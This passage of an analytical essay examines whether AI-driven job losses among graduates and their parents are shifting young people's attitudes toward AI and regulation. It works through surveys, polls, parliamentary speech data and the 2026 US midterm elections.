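Two of the fifteen estimates are significant, and chance would produce about one. All the changes in attitudes are tiny. A simpler analysis, which only tracked changes within each person, gave more consistent signs of a move to the left and a stronger sense of unfairness, but it couldn't rule out that other events had changed everyone's views over the same years. Inglese concluded that the effects on voting were weak and that exposed graduates had moved left on economic questions, though the second conclusion is stronger than the figures justify.

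The findings have since changed. Inglese's latest abstract, online by June 2026 and using data up to 2025, reports that graduates in more exposed fields see more unfairness in the system and are less supportive of Labour. The effects come from falling demand for the occupations their degrees lead to, and depend heavily on how specialized a field's skills are. In the 2025 version, the only significant result for Labour was greater support, and the sense of unfairness had not clearly changed after ChatGPT. Antoniades and colleagues cite that version as evidence that AI might move young people left, but this evidence now looks out of date.

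A change of government may explain the reversal on Labour. The Conservatives governed Britain until July 2024, and Labour has governed since. If graduates with worse prospects blame whoever is in office, they would first have moved slightly toward Labour and then away from it. Inglese had already noted in 2025 that the voting results resembled a reaction against the incumbent more than a turn to the far right. Upward and Wright found that British workers who lost their jobs also turned against the governing party. Still, the two versions use different numbers of survey waves, so the reversal may come partly from the data or the method.

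ChatGPT also may not have caused the changes. The comparison assumes that, without it, political views would have continued to change in similar ways among graduates in exposed and unexposed fields. That assumption could be wrong if anything else hurt business or computing graduates after 2022, such as higher interest rates.

Another of Inglese's papers, *Unmet Expectations and Attitudes toward the Role of Government*, gives more evidence on whether such reactions last. It combines 30 waves of two British household surveys and compares the income people expected in early adulthood with what they later earned. A gap between the two during the formative years strongly predicted views on government intervention in the economy, and the link persisted. It was stronger among people with more education and more privileged backgrounds.

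This research uses people's own expectations, whereas Kurer and van Staalduinen had to rely on an algorithm's predictions. It gives some support to the fourth premise, that the change in young people's politics lasts, and suggests that graduates from comfortable families may react more than most. But it covers disappointment from any cause. It also measures views of the state's economic role, and someone who wants the government to intervene in the economy may not want it to restrict AI. With Philipp Heyna and Djordje Milosav, Inglese is also studying whether economic insecurity draws conservative young men to the far right by undermining their expectation of being the family's provider.

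That project matters because earlier research found the clearest effects among men, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI on average. If men react more strongly but women lose more job openings, the average effect of AI on young people's votes will be hard to predict from the effects of robots.

### Workers who feel threatened

Researchers can also separate workers whom AI may help from those it may replace by asking people what they expect from it. In the British survey by Green and colleagues, workers who expected to gain from AI and the larger group who expected to lose were about equally supportive of redistribution, but they differed on immigration and on investment in education and training. Standard occupational scores did not explain these patterns.

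Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2025), in *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used large European surveys in which people generally saw AI as replacing labor rather than creating work. Those who held this view tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. If the view causes the disengagement, the people most afraid of losing work to AI may be among the least likely to press for rules on it. Robots similarly lowered turnout in American counties. But the link could also arise because people who already distrust the political system expect the worst from AI.

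What people want from a job also seems to affect how they react. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) analyzed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. A third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, 26% for the pay, 23% for the community and 17% for the status. The proportions were similar in blue-collar and white-collar jobs and across income levels.

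Workers who cared mostly about pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall and were the most supportive of redistribution. But among other workers, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is rigged rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their own industry.

This may help explain why redistribution is a poor guide to people's reactions. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if they could instead have a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and compensation wouldn't give them back what they valued most. The business graduate has never had the colleagues or standing of an office career, but he may have been looking forward to them. Jacobs can't show the direction of causation, since people who are pessimistic about politics may also be pessimistic about AI.

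A graduate can blame AI for a lack of jobs and still hold politicians responsible. Big Issue's *Is AI pushing jobless young graduates to the far right?* quotes Akky, a graduate from Leicester who had applied for more than 200 jobs in five months. She thought AI was taking junior jobs in finance, but she was angry at the government for doing nothing to support graduates and no longer cared much about voting. In the same article, the Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell said that frustrated graduates tend to lash out at immigrants, or at people they think diversity schemes have favored, rather than at technology. One interview and one expert's impression prove little, but neither suggests that replacement by AI leads directly to demands for regulation.

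### What may change as AI improves

AI can help a worker for years and then replace him without any change in his exposure score. If AI does six of the ten tasks in a father's job, he can spend more time on the other four, such as handling difficult clients and settling disputes, and his department gets more done. If AI can later do those four as well, the company may not need him. An index that measures only what AI could speed up might have rated his job as highly exposed from the start.

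So far, this change has mostly favored experienced workers. The gap for young Americans grew from 15% to 19% in about a year, but no similar gap opened for their older colleagues. If AI remains much better at written knowledge than at what people learn from practice, exposed parents could keep benefiting while their children have trouble starting careers. Exposure to AI would then be associated with conservative economic views among established workers and with anger at the government among new graduates, so Lall and Inglese could both be right.

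Age would divide people this way only while each new group of graduates had trouble getting hired. Companies that hire no juniors will eventually run out of experienced staff, unless AI can replace them too. Some may therefore start hiring juniors again, and the graduates they hire will gain the practical knowledge that now protects older workers. Their grievance might then fade as they get older, making it an age effect rather than a cohort effect.

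If AI also replaces experienced workers, the favorable results are likely to be the first to weaken. The ChatGPT used in the 2023 experiment was far less capable than current systems. According to the University of St.Gallen, Haslberger and colleagues think people may feel more at risk as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely. Bank managers who now oppose redistribution might begin to want it. In the American research, the local growth that seems to have helped the governing party could turn into job losses that hurt it.

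Replacement by AI will probably become more common among people starting their careers, because young workers' employment in exposed occupations was still falling further behind in mid-2026. Their parents' prospects are much less clear, and could affect how the children react. A father who is doing well out of AI can more easily pay his son's rent and tell him the technology is a good thing than a father who has lost his job to it. None of these studies compares the two kinds of family.

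## Whether the polls show a generation with its own view of AI

Opinion polls don't compare the two kinds of family either, because pollsters seldom ask adults what their parents do for a living. But polls can show whether young people as a group see AI differently from older people. Young people should differ if the fifth premise is true and the change in their politics is common enough to mark a generation.

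The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
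|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern among adults overall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known. Concern among adults under 30 also rose then, but it rose another 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while the figure for all adults hardly changed.

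### Catching up with older adults

In 2024 young adults were still the least worried age group, 20 points below people aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the gap was 4 points. For most of this time young people were adopting a view older people already held, which looks more like a period effect than a cohort effect.

Young adults have clearly overtaken only people aged 50 to 64, the age of many of their parents, in concern about AI. Concern in that older group fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, perhaps because AI has mostly spared established workers so far. The older group hasn't become optimistic about work in general, though. McClain and Park report that 72% of them expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next twenty years. Adults under 30 have caught up on that question too, rising from 61% in 2024 to 73%.

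Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the full sample of 3,488 people, but none for the under-30s. If about 400 respondents were under 30, their margin would be around 5 points. A 16-point rise would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point gap between the under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 could easily be.

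Agreement between young and old doesn't rule out a cohort effect. If young adults are normally 12 points less worried about a new technology than people over 65, as they were about AI in 2021, a gap of only 4 points would mean today's young adults are unusually worried for their age. But nobody knows whether the 2021 gap was normal, and polls alone can't separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

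Most of the recent rise among young people must come from people who changed their minds between 2024 and 2026. Anyone aged 18 to 27 in 2024 was still under 30 in 2026, so ten of the age group's twelve birth years were the same in both years. Opinions that changed this much in two years could presumably change back.

Young adults differ more from older adults when pollsters ask about harm instead of concern. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 48% of under-30s expected AI to affect society negatively over the next twenty years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Part of this gap arises because older people are less sure. Among respondents who expected either a positive or a negative effect, 77% of under-30s and 70% of those aged 65 and over chose negative, which narrows the gap from 13 points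 to 7.

Other polls also show young adults becoming more negative about AI, but they differ on how older adults compare. According to Gallup (2026), the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good fell after 2023, then rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and young adults in particular became more negative. Semafor puts the figure for 18- to 29-year-olds at nearly half. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, whereas Pew found in June that the under-30s were level with people aged 30 to 64.

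Age groups barely differ on the pace of AI, which is closer to a policy question. Gottfried and colleagues report that 61% to 65% of each age group think AI is advancing too quickly.

Some of young people's worries about AI have little to do with jobs. Among Americans who use chatbots, about 30% of those under 30 think the tools hurt their creativity, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over. If young people disliked AI because of its effect on writing or drawing, their generation would have its own view of the technology, but household exposure to automation wouldn't be the reason.

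### British students and teenagers

In Britain the young are no more hostile to AI than everyone else. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers in April 2026. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Answer | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
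|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57 | 56 | 55 | 37 |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22 | 28 | 34 | 10 |
| AI will make the job market much tougher for current students | 55 | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28 | 46 | 56 | 69 |
| AI companies should be closely regulated, even if that slows development | 66 | 57 | 63 | 66 |

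Employers differ from the other groups on job losses far more than young people differ from the public. Young people are also a little less likely than the public to want close regulation. Forty-five percent of the public said AI will leave today's young people worse off than their parents' generation in finding and keeping a job, compared with 40% of 16- to 29-year-olds and 37% of students.

Students use AI heavily but are pessimistic about its effect on jobs. In the King's College London survey, 77% used it for their studies at least a few times a month, while 46% of workers used it that often for their jobs. Students were also much more likely than the public to think AI is good for the country, by 47% to 28%. Yet 62% expected it to replace more than a quarter of entry-level jobs within three years, compared with 44% of the public. These views are compatible, since a student can find AI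 very useful for an essay and conclude that an employer will find it just as useful for a junior analyst's work.

Students are also more likely to give an opinion. On the civil unrest question, 31% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 10% of students. Excluding the undecided, the figures are 32% for the public and 38% for students, which halves the gap. Bobby Duffy, director of the Policy Institute at King's College London, notes in the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) that many people don't yet have firm views or much direct experience of AI's impact.

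One large difference between the generations is probably an effect of age. Among British workers aged 16 to 29, 44% thought AI would probably make them retrain for another career in their lifetime, compared with about 16% of those aged 45 to 64. A 60-year-old has few working years left in which to retrain, and today's 25-year-olds may answer as older workers do now when they reach that age.

Younger teenagers seem calmer. Bitesize, the BBC's study service, surveyed more than 4,500 people aged 13 to 16. *BBC Bitesize expands AI careers guide for teenagers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 36% worried AI could take jobs away from them and 37% thought it would reduce the number of opportunities. Two thirds would use AI to help them get a job. Doctor was still the job they wanted most, followed by engineer and teacher, according to Educate Magazine's *BBC Bitesize offers solution to teens' AI career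 fears*.

If 14-year-olds are less worried than 22-year-olds, the anxiety may be an age effect that comes with looking for a first job. The two British surveys worded their questions too differently to confirm this.

### Divisions within the young generation

The widest split King's College London found among students was between men and women. Among male students, 58% think AI is good for the country, compared with 38% of female students. That 20-point gap is about as wide as the one between students and the general public. Men were also more likely to think AI was improving their ability to think for themselves (41%) than making it worse (28%). Among women, 26% thought AI was improving this ability and 46% thought it was making it worse.

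Young women are warier of AI than young men, which complicates any prediction based on the research into job loss and robots. In the German studies, the link between such setbacks and support for the far right was stronger among men. The young people most hostile to AI and those most likely to turn to the radical right may therefore be largely different people.

Young people's views also differ by education. Among 16- to 29-year-olds, 46% are excited about new jobs from AI. The figure for students in that group is 56%, so it must be below 46% for the rest. Among British workers of all ages, graduates are more likely than other workers to be excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%), but also more likely to worry that it will replace them (45% against 34%).

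European evidence shows the opposite class pattern. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, describes a European Commission survey in which fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less educated workers. British graduates may be unusual, or the two surveys may have measured different fears, such as warehouse workers' worries about robots and lawyers' worries about chatbots. Neither result shows how class divides young people in particular. To find that out, pollsters would have to compare young people by their parents' occupations.

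### From a few households to a whole generation

Household exposure alone can shift a generation's average attitude only slightly if it affects few young people. Suppose a survey measures support for restricting AI on a scale from 0 to 100. If 5% of young people see a parent displaced, and each of them moves 10 points up the scale as a result, the generation's average rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect.

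The 5% is a reasonable guess, though it may be too high. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). If every worker faces the same risk, the chance that at least one of two working parents has lost a job this way is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. But some of the workers who reported losing a job to AI are probably wrong about the cause, and AI has so far affected young applicants more than people old enough to have grown children.

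Even if the 5% of young people whose parents have lost work to AI all went from unconcerned to concerned, the share of concerned young people would rise by only 5 points. Pew recorded a 16-point rise between 2024 and 2026, so at least 11 points must come from young people whose parents have not lost work to AI.

Some of those people will themselves have lost a job opening, as the business graduate did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% shortfall in exposed occupations, which had provided about 57% of young Americans' jobs. That shortfall equals roughly 11% of all jobs at that age (0.57 × 0.19), though AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

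Friends could matter more than either group. If job losses are spread at random, a young person with ten close friends has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having at least one whose parent was displaced. But layoffs cluster in particular towns, so fewer young people would have an affected friend, and those who did would have several. The next table adds these effects to the effect of a message that reaches everyone, using invented sizes for each shift.

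| Experience | Share of young people | Shift per person | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent displaced | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| A lost job opening | 11% | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| A friend's parent displaced | 40% | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| News or a general fear about AI | 100% | 3 points | 3.0 points |

A small effect on all young people can shift a generation's average view of AI more than a large effect on a few. If automation is to change that average, most of the change has to occur among young people whose households did not lose work to it.

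### Talk at home, friends, news and shared fear

Talking with parents is probably not the main way household exposure to automation shapes young people's attitudes toward technology. King's College London found that only 31% of British parents with children aged 11 to 29 had talked to them about how AI might affect their careers, and 29% had encouraged a career they thought AI was less likely to affect. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about AI's effect on those careers, so many evidently don't discuss the worry with their children. Children can still notice a parent's mood or loss of income even if the family never talks about AI.

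News of job losses does seem to spread between friends. In the poll that Talev reported, 27% of young Americans believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, whereas only about 3% of workers in the YouGov survey said they had lost one themselves. It is less clear whether hostility to AI spreads with the news. To show that it does, a pollster would have to compare the attitudes of people who know someone who lost a job to AI with those of people who don't, and account for the possibility that people who already dislike AI are quicker to blame it for a friend's layoff.

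The main evidence that news influences these views is timing. Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, before many parents could have lost work to a chatbot. Young people also encounter more of the discussion. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of under-30s had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of people aged 65 and over. Among British students, 63% thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025. This is only limited evidence of the influence of news, because the question itself supplied the prediction and some students may never have heard it before.

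Young people's fear of AI taking jobs also seems greater than its effect on jobs so far. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes a survey of 710 students and others early in their careers. Many were changing their plans because of AI, but the report found little evidence that entry-level jobs were disappearing, though only 30 employers took part. The fear has some basis, since 22% of employers that use AI in the larger King's College London survey had cut jobs or reduced hiring because of it.

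The effect of AI fear on behavior is easy to overstate. With the growth of AI in mind, 30% of British students said they would choose a different degree if they could start again. But 28% of people who already had a degree said the same, and some of them graduated decades before ChatGPT. Many of the students may therefore regret their choice of subject for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some of young people's worry about AI may also come from a more general pessimism. In Talev's poll, 78% of 18- to 34-year-olds said it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job if they were looking for one today. Someone who expects to struggle anyway may become more worried about AI without having met anyone it has harmed.

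News and shared fear are the most plausible explanations for the recent rise because they can reach enough people, but they reach older people too. Konduparty reports a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with little difference by age, gender or education. A fear this widespread changes attitudes across age groups. It would leave a cohort effect only if young people reacted more strongly or stayed afraid for longer, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts.

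### Data that could test the fifth premise

The existing polls can't link a young person's view of AI to a parent's job. Pew recruits one adult per household, and King's College London interviewed parents and young people from different families. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats its core questions and breaks down the answers by age, but its two rounds were only a few months apart.

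A better starting point is the German Socio-Economic Panel, which records parents' jobs and keeps interviewing their children as adults. If it regularly asked both generations whether the state should restrict AI, researchers could compare young people's views before and after a parent lost work, and check whether the parents had changed their minds first. The interviews would also need to record job applications and rejections, or the business graduate would again count as unaffected.

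The sample would have to be large. If 5% of young people have a displaced parent, a survey of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. Suppose 60% of that group want AI restricted, compared with 50% of the others. The margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 14 points. With 5,000 young people, it would be about 6 points, small enough to detect the difference.

Testing whether hostility to AI spreads through friends requires a different study design. Researchers could interview whole school classes, ask pupils to name their friends, and interview them again after a local employer automates. If friends are responsible, hostility should rise more among pupils whose own parents kept their jobs but whose friends' parents lost theirs than among pupils elsewhere in the same town. If news is responsible, hostility should rise just as much in towns without layoffs.

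Pew could start with the answers it already has. People who were 18 to 24 in 2021 were 23 to 29 in 2026, so they were in the youngest group in all six surveys. If Pew reported their answers by year of birth, and kept doing so after they turned 30, the results would show whether they stay concerned or whether the concern shifts to the next group of people looking for a first job.

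## From young people's attitudes to AI regulation

The sixth premise is that changes in young people's attitudes affect how they vote, and that their votes lead to regulation. This could fail even if Pew's later surveys show that today's young adults are still worried about AI at 35. Worried voters may care more about rent than about AI, or disagree about what the government should do. They may also get laws that have little to do with jobs.

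### Restriction, compensation and safety rules

A government can restrict AI by slowing it down or limiting its use, for instance by taxing companies that replace staff with software or by halting the construction of data centers. Or it can compensate people by paying for unemployment benefits, job programs or a basic income. Safety rules do neither of these things. For example, a law might require companies to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Software that checks invoices would easily pass that test, so the law would not bring back the junior post the business graduate wanted.

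Some proposals combine these aims. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* mentions a plan by two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar, to tax the use of AI and spend the money on job programs for affected workers. The tax would discourage companies from using AI, and the programs would compensate those workers.

Polls that ask about "regulation" don't show which of these policies respondents support. A poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". People who see that risk have a good reason to want regulation even if they never think about entry-level jobs.

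An experiment in seven countries suggests that the public cares a great deal about safety in AI regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They preferred governments to technology companies as the regulator of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI at work.

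Support for regulating AI rose with age and did not differ by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg take the second result to mean that people in all kinds of jobs share a concern about displacement. It could also mean that most respondents weren't thinking about jobs. Either way, it doesn't support the idea that people want regulation because AI threatens their own household's work, though occupation is a crude measure of that threat.

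### Showing workers AI doing their own tasks

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025) that provides more direct evidence. Workers watched videos of a language model performing the task they did most often at work. The videos raised support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

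This is some of the best support for the third premise, that the change is directed at technology. Worried workers in Spain reacted in much the same way. If that pattern is general, the many studies that measured only attitudes toward redistribution measured the wrong outcome.

The result seems to conflict with the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which people who used ChatGPT became less likely to want limits on AI. But the British participants got help with an email and a few texts, whereas the workers in the videos experiment saw a machine do the core of their job. People may welcome AI that helps them work and still object to AI that replaces them. A graduate who used a chatbot throughout university could have both reactions within a year.

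The experiment included only workers, so it provides no evidence about their children. Researchers could easily repeat it with students, using videos of AI doing the tasks they would do in their first year in the job they hope to get.

Learning about a threat can also make people want to organize. Golin and Rauh found that information about automation risk made workers more likely to say they would join a union for protection, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. The effect came mostly from people who learned their risk was higher than they had thought. Graduates who never got hired would find this harder to act on, because they have no workplace to organize.

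### Political messages and petitions

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 to test both whether people wanted a policy and whether they would do something to get it. Some respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

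In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. Few knew much about the subject. Only 24% correctly said that chatbots work by prediction, though 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
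|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement therefore persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. About 43% of the full sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did, perhaps partly because the link appeared at the end of the survey.

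Battiston and colleagues conclude that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies, but their figures are less clear. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, by similar amounts. Even the optimistic one had this effect, so reading anything about AI may simply have prompted people to tick more policies on the list. Support for a tax on robots did depend on the statements' content, and was higher after the pessimistic version than after the optimistic one.

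When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared, which is unsurprising after a single short text.

On average, the statements moved people toward the balanced petition and away from the extremes. But they pushed opinions further apart among people who were not in work, education or training, and among those whose occupations were highly exposed to AI. If these differences aren't due to chance, the people whose situation is most like the business graduate's are also the most open to a politician who takes a strong position for or against AI.

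### What parties say in parliament

Until recently, few politicians took a position on AI and work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317 of them, about one in 285, dealt with AI and work, though the subject was becoming more common. A language model then classified what each speaker wanted done. Its labels matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases on whether a speech was about AI and work, and somewhat less closely on the speaker's position.

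Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% promoted AI through investment and support for adoption, 21.8% involved regulation and restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. Much of the regulation and restriction category has little to do with displacement. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media made up 36.1% of it, while safeguards against job losses made up 27.2%, or only about 6% of all responses (0.218 × 0.272).

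Only radical-left parties mainly favored regulation and restriction, and about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view of AI presented it as a threat to work. Green parties divided evenly between promoting AI and regulating it. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often but still leaned toward promotion. Governing parties of all kinds tended to be more positive than opposition parties.

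Radical-right parties sided with conservatives and liberals. They described AI as an opportunity in more than three quarters of the speeches where they expressed a clear view, and wanted their countries to adopt it. Yet these parties gained votes where people were vulnerable to robots. If the welder's daughter turns to the radical right because of what happened to her father, she will probably help elect politicians who want more automation. The sixth premise would then fail, because her vote would push the rules in the opposite direction from any grievance against machines.

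Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, stable group of people who know they have lost out. Laws also depend on coalitions, courts and lobbying, so speeches are a poor guide to them. Chueri and Törnberg's data end six months before an election in which AI was much more prominent.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a regular campaign theme. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024, compared with 136 federal and gubernatorial races in 2026 that featured messages about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, which is a reason for some caution about its claim that the ads worked. But the growth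 is too large to be explained by the difference in what was counted. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses from AI, electricity bills linked to data centers and children's use of chatbots.

Voters' own priorities are harder to establish. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in one October poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, and 3% in another called AI the country's most important problem. Yet *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor. These figures can all be right, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major, and many people probably call an issue major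 when an interviewer suggests it.

The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centers. Those measures limit AI, but people may vote for them because they are worried about electricity bills or the view. Restrictions can therefore become law even if every earlier premise about households and jobs is false.

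*Driven by economic concerns, young adults voted in near-record numbers in midterm* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that 66% of voters aged 18 to 29 chose a Democrat for the House and 31% a Republican. Their top concern was the economy and jobs, with health care and the Iran war also important. Graduates who couldn't find work because of AI might well have answered "jobs", but that answer doesn't distinguish them from graduates who couldn't find work for other reasons.

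The campaign casts doubt on part of the argument by Battiston and colleagues, at least as it applies to American parties. They thought parties had good reason to avoid AI because messages about it don't mobilize people. Less than two years later, by October 2026, Democratic campaigns were spending more on ads about technology and AI than on ads about crime, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The experimental result may still hold. Young people's turnout was high for a midterm, but nobody knows how much of that, if any, was due to AI. The ads also differed from the statements in the experiment. They mostly attacked tax breaks for data centers and donations from technology billionaires. Unlike a general warning that AI might reduce employment, they gave voters someone to blame and a cost to taxpayers to be angry about. Repeating the experiment with the actual ads would show whether the wording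 or the passage of time made the difference.

### From the election to new laws

Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. He expects tough safety standards, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate chip exports, military uses of AI and how companies test their models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that lawmakers have promised under ten subject headings, none of which is employment.

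A young person who voted for AI regulation because of jobs could therefore get a strict AI law and still be unable to find a junior post. Irwin, Hashim and Ford argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that voters will judge Democrats in 2028 by whether the party's AI policies have affected their daily lives, and that this pressure is likely to divide the party. A safety law would do badly on that test even if it worked perfectly, because its main benefit would be preventing accidents, which voters would not notice in their daily lives.

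The industry can also still weaken or block new rules, but money did not win it the election. According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favor safety rules or tighter limits. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Many would presumably have lost anyway in such a bad year for their party.

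The industry had done better in the primaries. Alex Bores, who wrote an AI bill in the New York legislature, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after super PACs on both sides had spent $21.3 million on his race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The threat of a race like that can make other legislators careful even if the industry doesn't win many of them. Companies can also lobby over the details of a law long after most voters have stopped paying attention.

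### How much a generation's votes could count

Young voters have little influence in midterms, but their influence grows as they age. People under 30 cast 12% of the votes in the 2022 midterms, according to CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026). If they were 10 points more likely than everyone else to want AI restricted, the difference would raise support among all voters by 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points.

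Twenty years later, these people will be about 38 to 49. If everyone who comes of age after them has the same experience, the difference will extend to all voters under 50, who might cast 40% of the votes. The effect would then be 0.40 × 10 = 4 points.

That assumes nobody's view fades. Suppose instead that the difference halves every ten years, and that the 40% consists of 12% from people under 30, 13% from people in their thirties and 15% from people in their forties. The differences in the three age groups are then 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and the effect is 0.12 × 10 + 0.13 × 5 + 0.15 × 2.5 = 2.2 points. The table also shows what happens if only the original group, by then roughly the voters in their forties, ever had the experience:

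| Effect on all voters after 20 years | No fading | Halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every later group has the same experience | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Only the original group has it | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |

A grievance that fades but keeps recurring among new voters has more effect than a permanent one confined to a single group. Whether companies are still turning away graduates in 2040 may therefore matter more for AI policy than whether today's graduates stay angry.

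The 10-point difference is hypothetical, and the real difference may be in the opposite direction. In the seven-country experiment, older people were more supportive of regulating AI, and the British poll by King's College London found that they were also more supportive of closely regulating AI companies. If young people are less supportive and stay that way, their growing share of the vote will make it harder to restrict AI.

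Low youth turnout would also reduce the effect. Only 27% of 18- to 29-year-olds voted in 2026, although that was the second-highest rate for a midterm in 30 years. According to CIRCLE's initial figures, they cast 10% of all votes, which would cut the first year's effect from 1.2 points to 1.

Even a 4-point rise in support for political intervention, from 64% to 68%, might change very little, because most people already want it. Few voters would switch parties over AI, but if 5% of a group that casts 40% of the votes did so, they would account for 2% of all votes, enough to decide a close race. A generation could therefore have more influence through a small minority who care intensely than through a modest change in its average opinion.

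### Lasting support for restriction

Young people are most likely to keep wanting restrictions on AI if they can see that it took the work, if it goes on taking entry-level work for many years, and if a major party offers to limit it. The videos experiment suggests that seeing AI take the work can produce support for an automation tax. The midterms suggest that the Democrats might be that party in the United States. In most of the other parliaments, voters who want limits on AI would have to choose the radical left.

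Heavy use of AI makes this outcome less likely, since people seldom want to lose a tool they rely on. But a student can use a chatbot every day and still want to tax employers who replace staff with one. Young people could therefore keep supporting rules aimed at employers long after a general slowdown in AI had become unpopular.

### Compensation with acceptance of AI

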